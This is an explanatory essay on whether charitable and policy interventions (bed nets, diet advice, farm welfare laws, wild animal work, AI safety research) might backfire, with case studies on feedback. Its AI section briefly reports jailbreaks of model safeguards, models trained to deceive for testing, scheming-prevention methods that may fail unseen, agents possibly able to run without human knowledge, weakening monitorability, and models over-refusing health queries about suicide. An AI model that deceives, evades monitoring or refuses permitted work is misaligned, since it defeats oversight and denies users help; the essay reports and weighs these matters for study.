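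Ben Millwood, a participant in the 2024 discussion, argues that a donor who gives to global health does far more harm to animals by not funding animal charities than by increasing meat consumption.

Grilo's estimates support this. Spending $2.98 on campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens would offset the harm an average person does to animals in a year. For an average Nigerian, the figure is about 46 cents a year, or $23 over 50 years, which is less than 1% of what it usually costs to save a life through a bed net charity. The estimate is less sensitive to the moral weight of chickens than r is, because a lower weight reduces both the harm to chickens and the value of the campaigns.

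A donor who cares about animals would do well to fund an animal charity too, but this doesn't settle whether the bed nets do more good than harm, because the two donations are separate. Plant also points out that the animal charity helps different animals from the ones the rescued person eats. And if saving the person did more harm than good, someone who cared only about consequences would fund the animal charity and skip the rescue.

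For bed nets in poor rural areas, r from farmed animals is probably below 1 on current diets. However, someone who gives chickens and shrimp high moral weights can defend an average above 1, especially over a child's whole life. This supports the parity argument's first premise for that person. It does little to support the second, because most people who pay for nets give animals so little weight that the sign seems obvious to them.

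### Replacing beef with chicken

Some climate advice has a similar problem. Using data from about 38,700 farms, Poore and Nemecek (2018) found that beef from dedicated herds causes around 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of meat, compared with about 10 for poultry. Switching from beef to chicken therefore looks like an easy way to cut emissions.

An American steer yields roughly 370 kilograms of carcass and a chicken about 2.3, so producing the same weight of meat takes about 160 times as many chickens. Chickens live for only about seven weeks, so the difference in total time animals spend on farms is smaller.

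| For one tonne of meat | Beef | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Animals killed | 3 | 435 |
| Years of animal life | 4 | 56 |
| Emissions (tonnes) | 100 | 10 |

A food's rank can depend on whether we count the number of animals affected or the days they suffer. *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (JLRiedi, 2026) describes scales covering both measures from Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates. Eggs rank high on days of suffering but lower on number of animals, because one hen lays many eggs. Chicken ranks worse than beef on both measures.

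Grilo values the harm that a tonne of emissions does to people at 0.00957 years of healthy life, so avoiding 90 tonnes gains about 0.9 years. Each chicken-year counts as a loss of 0.754 years, so 56 chicken-years add up to a loss of 42, and r, the ratio of loss to gain, is about 49. If the chickens' welfare is −0.5 instead of −2.27, the loss is about 9 years and r is about 11. Sparing cattle adds to the gain, which doubles if their welfare is also −0.5 and they count as much as pigs, and r is then about 5. At the lowest moral weight for chickens, however, r is below 0.3.

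For anyone who gives chickens a moral weight near the published median, telling people to replace beef with chicken does more harm than good, a problem that replacing beef with beans avoids. This is one of the clearest cases for the parity argument's first premise, because the number of animals is well known and the dispute is almost entirely about their moral weight. Governments seldom consider the problem because official decisions often ignore animal welfare, as Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis*. Americans keep eating more chicken, mostly for reasons unrelated to the climate. Consumption rose from 81 pounds a person in 2005 to 96 in 2021, according to industry figures that Plant cites.

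### Welfare laws and imports

A law that improves conditions on farms usually raises costs, so production can move to places without the law, as it does with carbon leakage. Suppose a share s of production moves abroad. If b is how badly off the animals were before the reform, n is how badly off they are under the new rules and w is how badly off they are abroad, then

r = s × (w − n) ÷ (b − n)

If foreign farms are like the old domestic ones, r equals s. Backfire is possible only if foreign farms are worse than the old domestic ones and a large share of production moves abroad.

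In 1999 Britain banned sow stalls, which are too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn around in. Over the next decade its pig herd shrank by about 40%, and imports replaced much of the pork. The British pig industry estimated that about 70% of imported pork came from farms whose methods would have been illegal in Britain. If the ban caused the whole decline and those farms were like British farms before the ban, r was about 0.3. The true figure is probably lower, because a strong pound and outbreaks of disease also hurt British farmers. The European Union restricted sow stalls in 2013, which brought other European farms closer to the British standard.

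California avoided much of this by applying its rules on space for hens to all eggs sold in the state from 2015, including imports. Mullally and Lusk (2018) estimated that by July 2016 California had about 35% fewer hens than it would have had without the rules. Imports from other states made up for the loss at first but later fell too, and prices averaged 22% higher. At higher prices, people buy fewer eggs and farmers keep fewer hens, which adds to the gain if the hens' lives are bad.

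### Cage-free hens and slower-growing chickens

Cage-free hens can walk, perch and lay in nests, but they can also peck each other to death or pile up and smother. In the Coalition for Sustainable Egg Supply's trial on one American farm, roughly 12% of hens in a cage-free aviary died before the end of laying, compared with about 5% in conventional cages. Some animal advocates took such figures as a sign that cage-free campaigns were making hens worse off.

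Later data are more reassuring. Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2021) combined records from 6,040 commercial flocks, totalling 176 million hens, in 16 countries. Mortality in aviaries fell by 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year as farmers gained experience, and in recent years it did not differ between caged and cage-free flocks. A country just starting to switch may still have several years of higher mortality.

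Even the early figures don't imply that cage-free reforms backfire. In a Rethink Priorities example, a caged hen is 50% as badly off as she could be and a cage-free hen 25%. For 100 hens over a year, the gain equals sparing one hen 25 years at the worst possible level. If seven more hens died, each death would have to be as bad as three and a half years at that level to cancel the gain. If the gain were only a fifth as large, each death would still have to be as bad as more than eight months at that level. For cage-free reforms r is probably far below 1, so they only weakly support the parity argument's first premise.

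Reforms for chickens raised for meat are less clearly beneficial, because slower-growing breeds live longer. The Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how long animals spend in pain, estimates that these breeds live about 56 days instead of 42 to 47. If each day were as bad as before, total suffering would rise by about a quarter, so the average day must involve at least a fifth less suffering for the birds to benefit. The project estimates that the change prevents at least 33 hours of disabling pain per bird. For milder pain, its best estimate is 79 hours prevented, with a range from 260 hours prevented to 99 hours added. The reform is very likely good for chickens if severe pain matters much more than mild pain, as most people who have felt both would say it does.

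## Effects of land use and conservation on wild animals and insects

Slower-growing chickens eat more before slaughter, so farmers need more land to grow their feed, and other animals already live on that land. Biofuel mandates, bed nets that save people who will need food, and nature reserves that keep farmers out also change how people use land. Almost any such change affects the number of wild animals, most of which are tiny.

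An area can feed more animals when its plants grow faster and people take less of what grows. Temperate forest produces about 1,250 grams of carbon in new plant matter per square metre each year. Cultivated land produces about 650, and people and livestock eat much of that. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combines measurements from about 500 sites and estimates that the world's soils contain about 10<sup>19</sup> arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans), or more than a billion for each person. Around 95% are mites or springtails (tiny jumping relatives of insects).

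Ploughing up a forest reduces the number of wild animals and insects. This harms them if their lives are good on balance, but prevents suffering if their lives are mostly suffering.

### Whether most wild animals have bad lives

Many species produce large numbers of offspring and give them little or no care. If the population is stable, only about one offspring per parent survives to breed. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen argues from this that most sentient beings may not have lives worth living, because they starve, fall ill or are eaten soon after birth. In one study of common wall lizards, only 48 of 194 young reached sexual maturity.

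In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering should exceed enjoyment for the average wild animal. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) corrected an error in the model, and the corrected version doesn't show which is greater. Some people argue that evolution would make unavoidable suffering milder, since intense pain burdens an animal and can't help it if it has no way to escape. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, thinks such reasoning reveals little either way and would rather study the lives of representative animals.

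Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, argue that many wild animals may have good lives. Predators usually kill within minutes, and fear can dull pain. For example, rats that encounter a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. Browning and Veit also complain that pessimists list hunger, disease and parasites but seldom list pleasures. They don't claim to have settled the question, because hardly anyone has measured welfare in the wild.

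The point about brief deaths works better for a deer than for a fish that dies the day it hatches, but early death doesn't settle whether total welfare is positive or negative either. Suppose 1,000 young hatch, 998 die within a day, and the other two live for 300 good days each. If each early death is as bad as one adult day is good, the total is 600 − 998 = −398. If it is half as bad, the total is 600 − 499 = +101. Wild Animal Initiative's *Age-specific survivorship frames the expected value of wild animal welfare* explains that average welfare depends on both how good life is at each age and how many animals reach that age.

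### Feed for slower-growing chickens

Grilo estimates that for each year of a slower-growing chicken's life, farmers need an extra 31 square metres of cropland for a year. The effect on soil animals depends on what the cropland replaces. The table gives average densities from Rosenberg and colleagues' data.

| Land | Mites and springtails per square metre |
|---|---|
| Temperate forest | 170,000 |
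| Tropical forest | 100,000 |
| Tropical savanna and grassland | 57,000 |
| Cropland | 24,000 |
| Pasture | 14,000 |

If the new cropland replaces tropical savanna, as Grilo assumes, each square metre loses 33,000 animals, so each chicken-year means about a million fewer mites and springtails. By Grilo's figures, the reform itself is worth about 0.7 years of healthy human life per chicken-year. The offset ratio is then

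r = 1,000,000 × average welfare × moral weight ÷ 0.7

where a welfare of 1 is the best life the animal could have.

| Moral weight of a mite or springtail | r if average welfare is −0.4 | r if average welfare is +0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 (Grilo's estimate) | −23 | 23 |
| 0.000002 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.00000004 (in proportion to neurons) | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The average welfare of soil arthropods determines whether the side effect is good or bad, and their moral weight determines whether it outweighs the effect on the chickens. With Grilo's weight, the reform does either 24 times as much good as it seems to or far more harm than good. If the cropland replaces pasture instead, the number of soil arthropods rises and the two columns swap signs.

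The last row weights mites by neurons but leaves the chickens' weight unchanged, so it doesn't justify ignoring the mites. If chickens were weighted by neurons too, r would be about 3 in one direction or the other. Ignoring the mites would require a reason to think that they feel nothing, or that weight falls faster than the number of neurons.

None of these inputs is reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues say their figures for particular kinds of land deserve more caution than the global total, partly because most sampling sites are in rich countries. *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails* reports that springtails are very common in some landscapes that people have altered, so farming may reduce their numbers less than the table suggests. The welfare figures are even less reliable. Grilo got them by asking Google's chatbot Gemini and puts the chance that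 soil animals have bad lives at only 55 to 59%.

### What this does to advice about diet and aid

In 2013 the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out a conflict between what some animal advocates believed and what they funded. They believed that the suffering of wild animals far exceeds that of farmed animals, but they also paid for advertisements promoting veganism. Producing meat generally takes more land than producing plant food, so an advertisement that persuades people to eat less meat leaves more room for wild animals. On the advocates' own view, its immediate effect would be to increase suffering.

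Some of them replied that new vegans might eventually care about wild animals and find ways to help them. Shulman answered that advocates who rely on this argument can't also present vegan advertising as a proven way to reduce suffering. He didn't say whether wild animals' lives are good or bad. He noted that the conflict disappears for anyone who thinks insects and other small invertebrates have no relevant experiences.

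Grilo later quantified the problem and included soil nematodes, which are microscopic worms. Grilo assumed about 50 nematodes for every mite or springtail, and nematodes made up 93% of the estimated effect of turning savanna into cropland. By this estimate, the 2024 campaign of Veganuary, which encourages people to go vegan for January, harmed soil animals about 3,700 times as much as it helped farmed ones. Grilo (2025), in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, also counts ants and termites. With these included, even replacing beef with beans looks harmful, because it frees land for wild animals.

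Counting soil animals also reversed Grilo's earlier conclusion about bed nets. The people saved need cropland, which reduces the number of soil animals. The 2025 estimate assumes that soil animals have bad lives, so it treats this reduction as a benefit, one that outweighs the harm to farmed animals. A small change in the 55 to 59% probability that their lives are bad could reverse the conclusion again.

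Effects on wild animals therefore support the parity argument's first premise for anyone who gives mites or worms even a little moral weight. This support relies on guesses about what these animals' lives are like, since nobody has measured any harm or benefit to them.

### Protecting species or preventing suffering

Conservationists mostly try to protect species and ecosystems, and accept some suffering to do so. In New Zealand, for example, they kill rats, stoats and possums to save native wildlife. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications for conservation* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) describes a growing movement to make the welfare of individual animals the main goal instead.

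That change would call ordinary conservation into question. Nature reserves also protect predators and parasites, and reintroducing wolves helps wolves as a species but harms the deer they eat. Some philosophers hope that people will use genetic engineering to turn predators into plant-eaters, though they agree that nobody could do this responsibly now.

Sandler and Palmer also note that if wild lives are mostly bad, nobody can improve them, and welfare matters more than other environmental values, then the huge loss of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years looks like a good thing. Critics take this as a reason to reject the view. A conservationist can avoid the conclusion by valuing species for their own sake or by doubting that most wild lives are bad. The sign of a nature reserve's net effect can therefore depend entirely on values, even when everyone agrees on which animals will live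 there.

Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), accept that suffering in the wild is a reason to help, but argue that we have no grounds for expecting large interventions to reduce it. One of their examples is a proposal to spread genes that make prey species have fewer young. The prey might then die out and their predators might starve. Giving the predators edible plants could create new competition for the surviving prey. Climate change makes these effects even harder to predict.

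Delon and Purves concede that their argument may also undermine other interventions in nature, though values such as ecosystem health could still justify some of them. They do not object to freeing a deer from a fence, and they recommend starting with small experiments.

*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) replies with a method for choosing among interventions. According to Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, the method discounts the expected benefit of interventions that disturb ecosystems and gives extra weight to irreversible damage. Vaccination against painful diseases would do well by this test, and islands would be good places to try riskier ideas. In practice, this is close to what Delon and Purves recommend. The main disagreement is about whether small trials could ever justify large-scale action.

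### Graham's argument for equal standards

In 2025 Mal Graham, who has worked on wild animal welfare for six years, argued that people who call the cause intractable hold it to a stricter standard than other causes. She addresses readers who think animals matter and judge actions mainly by their consequences.

Her main example is bird-safe glass, which has visible patterns that stop birds from flying into it. Collisions with windows may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America. Preventing them seems obviously good, but Graham lists several reasons for doubt:

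- Some birds die quickly after a collision and others take days or weeks, and nobody knows how many suffer each fate.
- A bird that avoids the window gains perhaps one or two years and then dies some other way, most often in the jaws or claws of a predator. If that death is much worse, the extra years may not make up for it.
- More birds could mean fewer insects and less food for competitors. One study found that collisions had no detectable effect on bird populations, but other experts dispute it.

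Graham then describes four ways that people handle indirect effects, without endorsing any of them.

Graham thinks the most common approach is spotlighting, which means counting effects only on a chosen group. Someone assessing a health programme in Malawi counts the people of Malawi but not the chickens they eat or the insects on their farms. Critics of wild animal work, however, expect it to account for effects on millions of species. If a health charity may count only people, a campaign for bird-safe glass should be allowed to count only birds. Graham finds it thoughtless to ignore the insects those birds eat, but she thinks ignoring affected animals is equally a problem for the health charity.

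Other people start by considering everyone an intervention affects and leave out only the effects they are clueless about, as in bracketing. A supporter of bird-safe glass could then count the effects on birds, and on the insects they eat if those effects are clear enough, while setting aside the rest of the ecosystem. This makes wild animal work much easier if it is legitimate. Otherwise, cluelessness about wild animals is also a problem for people working on global health and AI safety.

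A donor can instead assign a precise probability to every effect, as Grilo does. Graham objects that when the total is close to zero, a little new evidence can change its sign. A movement that supported bird-safe glass one month and opposed it the next would achieve little. That is a good practical objection, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

The most cautious donors look for ecologically inert interventions, which improve animals' lives without changing populations or the wider ecosystem. Graham's examples include stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter and replacing rat poison on islands with fertility control. Cage-free reforms might qualify if they don't change land use, but Grilo estimates that they need about 1.5 extra square metres of cropland per hen each year. Slower-growing chickens clearly don't qualify. Neither do bed nets or most AI policies, since a law that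 speeds up or delays advanced AI would also affect mining and land use.

Graham concludes that either wild animal welfare is not uniquely intractable or everything is intractable. Like the parity argument, this conclusion doesn't show that any of the causes does good. The causes also differ within the spotlight. Trials have shown that bed nets prevent deaths among the people who receive them, but nobody has shown that bird-safe glass makes birds' lives better overall. Graham replies, plausibly, that ordinary research could answer this narrower question, but donors don't have the answer yet.

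#### Objections and replies

A commenter objected that Graham had left out lack of public support, which may be the biggest obstacle to helping wild animals. She replied that 22 cities already have rules on bird-safe glass and that California has banned some especially harmful rat poisons. Another commenter suspected that these laws passed because they protect pets, children and birds of prey, or for conservation, and doubted that voters would do as much for smaller animals.

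Others defended spotlighting on the grounds that people have long ignored side effects on other groups without disaster. Graham replies that this may be true for humans, but that it is far from clear that progress in human health has been good for animals.

Some people asked why cluelessness should stop anyone from acting. If we can't tell whether bird-safe glass is better than doing nothing, both choices seem permissible. Graham agrees that both may be permissible, but says a donor with limited money should prefer something that looks reliably good. She worries that this rule would favour tiny improvements over any attempt to transform how people treat animals.

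The last objection is that different causes needn't share a standard, just as someone choosing between two art museums needn't justify the choice in the way a health charity would. Graham replies that she wants people who disagree about causes to keep comparing them and learning from each other's methods. Her reply won't persuade a donor who cares about only one cause. But anyone who defends AI safety work by pointing to bed nets is already comparing causes, and so has to hold both to the same standard.

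## How backfire is detected and corrected

A critic could hold bed nets and AI safety work to the same standard and still prefer bed nets, because someone would probably notice if they did harm and put a stop to it. In premises, with the conclusion last, the argument runs:

1. Health and climate programmes soon produce evidence of any harm they do.
2. Charities and governments can then fix or end the harmful ones.
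3. AI safety work produces no such evidence.
4. So sign uncertainty is a bigger problem for AI safety work.

Feedback is valuable even if the odds at the start are no better. Suppose a programme would run for ten years and is equally likely to gain or lose 100 a year. If nobody ever finds out which, its expected value is 0. If a trial gives the answer after t years, and the programme ends if it is harmful, then

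expected value = 0.5 × 100 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 × t = 500 − 50t

This is 400 if the result takes two years and 100 if it takes eight. For feedback to work this way, four conditions have to hold:

- Someone measures the outcome that might get worse, as well as the one that should improve.
- There is a comparison group, which shows what would have happened without the programme.
- The result arrives before the decision is irreversible.
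- Someone is able and willing to stop.

### A loan programme that closed within two years

In northern Bangladesh, farm work is scarce and food is expensive in the weeks before the autumn harvest. The charity Evidence Action ran No Lean Season, which offered poor households a small interest-free loan so that one member could travel for work. VoxDev's *The path to scale* reports that an early trial had raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%, and that people in those households ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. GiveWell made the programme a top charity in November 2017.

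That autumn the programme offered loans to 158,155 households, up from 16,268 the year before, while researchers ran a new randomised trial. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that Evidence Action began discussing the preliminary results in July 2018. The loans had no detectable effect on migration, income or consumption. GiveWell halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness and removed the programme from its list of top charities.

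In February 2019, staff reported that No Lean Season's government licences might be improper and that an official had asked for a bribe. Evidence Action dropped the local partner that ran the programme, then closed the programme in June (GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*). One funder had already suspended its funding after learning of the problems (Global Innovation Fund's *No Lean Season*).

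More than 40,000 labourers took loans in the 2017 programme (Evidence Action's *Exited Programs*), but many of them would probably have travelled anyway. Without a comparison group, the number of loans would have made the programme look like a success. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) explains that the local partner judged loan officers by how many loans they made. The easiest way to make a loan was to find someone who already planned to go.

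The researchers also checked whether the loans could backfire if thousands of people migrated at once and took jobs from other migrants. To test this, they gave no loans to some villages even though most villages around them got loans. People in the villages without loans became slightly more likely to migrate, which is good evidence that the loans didn't crowd them out. It is weaker evidence that the loans didn't take jobs from workers who already lived where the migrants went.

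Trials like this can easily miss rare harms. In January 2019 a coal truck hit a shed at a brick kiln and killed 13 people sleeping inside, five of them from households that had received No Lean Season money. GiveWell saw no good reason to think the programme made such accidents more likely overall. If it did, a trial that measured migration and income would be unlikely to show the increase.

The programme met all four conditions for the outcomes that the trial measured. However, Evidence Action stopped a programme that seemed not to work, which is easier to find out than that a programme does net harm. It also closed the programme before the results of a second large trial were available. Mitchell and colleagues later found that the 2018 loans had raised migration by 12 percentage points in the original districts, though not in new ones. The pilots had raised it by 25 to 40 points. GiveWell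 agreed with the closure because the money could do more good elsewhere, and said it did not consider the programme "bad" or "ineffective".

PlayPumps, which Greaves (2020) described in a talk to students, are a clearer case of backfire. Donors spent millions of dollars on these roundabouts, which pumped water when children played on them. Thousands were installed across Africa, often replacing hand pumps that turned out to be better. The harm was fairly easy to discover because villagers had used both kinds of pump.

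### Arsenic in Bangladesh's wells

Pond water in Bangladesh used to give many children severe and sometimes fatal diarrhoea. In the 1970s, UNICEF worked with the government to install tube wells, narrow pipes with a hand pump that draw cleaner water from underground. People eventually drilled about 10 million. The British Geological Survey tested the water's purity, but not for arsenic, according to Undark. Arsenic occurs naturally in the ground there, and standard water tests at the time did not include it.

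Smith, Lingas and Rahman (2000), in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*, give most of the history in this table.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | A skin specialist in Calcutta, India, identifies the first patients with skin damage from arsenic |
| 1987 | The known patients now include several from Bangladesh |
| 1993 | Tests confirm arsenic in Bangladeshi wells |
| 1997 | UNICEF says it has passed its target of "safe" water for 80% of Bangladeshis |
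| 1997 | The government authorises a survey of 200 affected villages |
| 1998 | A survey of 41 districts finds that 35% of samples exceed the national limit |

A test confirmed arsenic in Bangladesh's well water ten years after the first patients appeared, and the government's survey came four years after that. The chemist Dipankar Chakraborti warned repeatedly before anyone traced the danger to the wells (American Scientist's *No One Checked*).

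By 1998 about 21 million people were drinking water with more arsenic than the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre. Roughly twice as many were drinking water above the World Health Organization's limit of 10. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that drinking a litre a day at 50 micrograms over a lifetime could cause up to 13 cancer deaths per 1,000 people. At that rate, about 270,000 of the 21 million would die of cancer, and many of their wells contained far more than 50 micrograms.

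For years, the wells met none of the four conditions. Nobody measured arsenic or compared the long-term health of people with and without wells. Skin damage typically appears about ten years after exposure begins, and skin cancer usually takes more than twenty. In northern Chile, cancer deaths from arsenic kept rising for 40 years after the worst exposure began, even though the water had since improved. By the time doctors saw patients in large numbers, people who would fall ill later had already been exposed.

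The harm from Bangladesh's tube wells was also hard to stop. Evidence Action could end its programme by no longer making loans, but three-quarters of Bangladesh's tube wells belonged to families and other private owners by 2000. About two decades after the contamination was discovered, 20 million people were still drinking contaminated water, and an estimated 43,000 were dying from it each year, according to a Human Rights Watch report covered in the South China Morning Post's *The ‘largest mass poisoning of a population in history’*.

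Arsenic leaves distinctive marks on the skin. If it had caused only lung and bladder cancer, which have many other causes, doctors might have taken much longer to suspect the water. Even a survey that looks for the harm can miss a lot of it. The survey in 200 villages found skin damage in 0.4% of people, whereas a more detailed study of four villages with contaminated wells found it in 29% of adults.

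These deaths do not prove the wells backfired. If arsenic kills 43,000 people a year, r is above 1 only if the wells prevent fewer deaths than that from dirty pond water, and the number they prevent is very uncertain without a comparison group. But much of the loss was avoidable. Most of the wells sampled in 1998 were within the national arsenic limit, so many families could have switched to a neighbour's well if someone had tested the wells earlier.

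The good results that UNICEF did measure may have made things worse, because wider access to wells and fewer germs in the water were reasons to drill more. Quick feedback on the intended outcome can make a hidden harm grow faster.

### What trials of health programmes leave out

A bed net trial counts malaria cases and deaths among people, but not the chickens that a surviving child will eat as an adult, or the people in another country who are later bitten by insecticide-resistant mosquitoes. Researchers could study some of these effects separately, but they seldom do, and the results would probably come long after the nets had worn out.

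Greaves notes that GiveWell's model of bed nets has become much more complete. In 2012 it basically counted only the deaths of young children, but by 2020 it also included non-fatal illness, stillbirths, lower immunity to malaria and insecticide resistance. It still left out almost all effects on population size in later generations, and nobody can run a trial to measure a net's effects in 100 years. GiveWell could change its mind about cash transfers after researchers measured neighbours' incomes, but no similar study can measure how the transfers affect the neighbours' descendants several generations later.

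Climate policy gets worse feedback than health programmes because there is only one atmosphere, so researchers have no control group. Scientists still disagree about how much the 2020 shipping rule warmed the planet. The United States keeps expanding its biofuel mandate while researchers dispute whether corn ethanol reduces emissions. The first premise of the feedback argument therefore holds mainly for effects on people that appear within a few years in places researchers study.

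*Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* makes a broader case for relying on feedback, arguing that focusing on the long term destroys the means by which people make progress. This is a fair warning about projects that nobody can check, but a donor who looks only at measurable effects still doesn't know the sign of the effects that can't be measured.

### Feedback in AI safety work

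The third premise is too strong, because some AI safety work gets results within days. To test a safeguard, researchers try to make a model give harmful answers with the safeguard on and then with it off. In December 2025 the UK government reported that its testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation. Every system they tested still had some weakness. All four conditions can hold for a safeguard's effect on harmful answers. Testers can count the answers and compare them with those of the unprotected model, and the company can change the safeguard before or after release.

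Researchers can also train a model to deceive people and then check whether their methods detect the deception, which they know is there. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that AI safety used to be frustrating work with little feedback, but that most of it now has measurable outcomes.

The test can still miss side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests. One developer of health software complained online that newer models had become unusable with patients who mention suicide, so the company had to keep using older ones. This is only one person's report, but it shows that model developers learn of some side effects through customer complaints.

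Other effects don't produce this kind of feedback. Karnofsky gives the example of a method for stopping AI systems from scheming against people. Developers might adopt it in place of a better one, or it might work well enough to make them think the problem is solved. In both cases, the method could pass every test on current models. It might also fail on future models with different abilities, which nobody can test yet. Despite the better feedback, Karnofsky puts the chance that such work improves the very long run only slightly above 50%. He thinks 60% is a more reasonable estimate for people who aim at effects of smaller scope.

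*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post co-written by Luc Brinkman, calls this problem "hidden failure". A project can have users, citations and funding while doing nothing about the risk, or adding to it. The tube wells had the same problem, since their users were easy to count.

Political backfire is also hard to detect. A campaigner can see whether a law passes, but not whether politicians would otherwise have passed a better one, or whether the campaign turned someone influential against safety rules.

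#### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

One of the main worries about AI safety work is that it speeds up AI development, but even measuring the speed of development is difficult. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent over eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for anyone else to check.

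This estimate doesn't show how much safety research contributed to the speed. To find out, researchers would need a similar company that had done no safety research. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they differ in staff, money and computing power, so there is no good comparison group.

Outside evaluators can still catch mistakes quickly. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion and had missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). These reviews came much faster than the response to arsenic. Evaluators also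 look for dangers before anyone has been hurt. Earlier in 2026, with access to internal models at four companies, METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge (*Progress Report* (2026)).

However, this kind of feedback may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

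The feedback argument is therefore right about effects on people over the next few years. Trials can show whether bed nets save lives, but no test shows whether AI safety work as a whole has made a catastrophe less likely. Neither cause gets useful feedback about its effects on distant generations, so the argument gives no reason to prefer bed nets on that basis. But someone who supports AI safety work mainly to protect people alive today can't answer the argument by pointing to bed nets' unknown effects in the far future. Bangladesh's tube wells are a closer comparison, and they count against relying on slow feedback. It took ten years to trace the arsenic to the wells, and AI companies would replace their models many times in that period.

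## How AI safety work differs from health, animal and climate work

Slow feedback would be less of a problem if AI safety work rarely did harm. But people in the field describe several ways it could:

- It could speed up AI development, because methods that make a model safer often make it more useful too.
- It could give false reassurance, by making companies or governments think they have solved the problem.
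- It could polarise politics, so that influential people come to oppose safety rules.
- It could help a small group seize power, since obedient AI systems would obey that group too.
- It could harm AI systems themselves. If some of them have experiences that matter morally, controlling them might be a form of mistreatment.

Most of the evidence about these harms is anecdotal. On polarisation, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible people worried about AI became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their demands for extreme action made a backlash inevitable. He may be right, but many of those people wanted to restrain companies like his, and nobody knows how politicians would have reacted to calmer campaigners.

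Karnofsky raised two stranger possibilities in his 80,000 Hours interview. A human dictator might be more likely than a rogue AI to cause suffering on purpose, so preventing an AI takeover could do harm if it made a human one more likely. AI systems might also turn out to have better values than people, and people would then regret having learned to control them completely. Nobody can test either idea yet, but there is more evidence about whether safety work speeds up AI.

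### Whether safety-minded people speed up AI

Critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop the method, but it also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users.

Christiano defends alignment research by arguing that the field is small, so one more researcher adds noticeably to it, while that person's accidental contribution to AI capabilities is tiny compared with everyone else's work to advance them. This is a good argument for a typical researcher, but it is weaker for someone whose ideas turn out to be unusually useful to AI companies.

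Some people who worry about AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, and they work on capabilities partly because they want careful companies to stay ahead. In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky said he expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shares his view of the danger left the AI companies, because other people would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would like progress to be slower, but thinks their leaving would do more harm than good. A safety-minded company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and find out what advanced models can do.

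Karnofsky has a large personal interest in this question. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who co-founded the company. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in the company at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called this a legitimate concern and said people should assess his arguments instead of trusting him.

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) gives the opposite advice in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter of 8 October. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model. He admits there are real reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that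 is trying to build safe-by-design AI and wants to hire these employees.

Others who share Bengio's concern have made more limited criticisms. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, describes a plan to race ahead, then pause and use the lead for alignment research, but expects the lead to be less than a month. However, CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices.

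#### What faster progress at Anthropic implies

METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes this dispute more important. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

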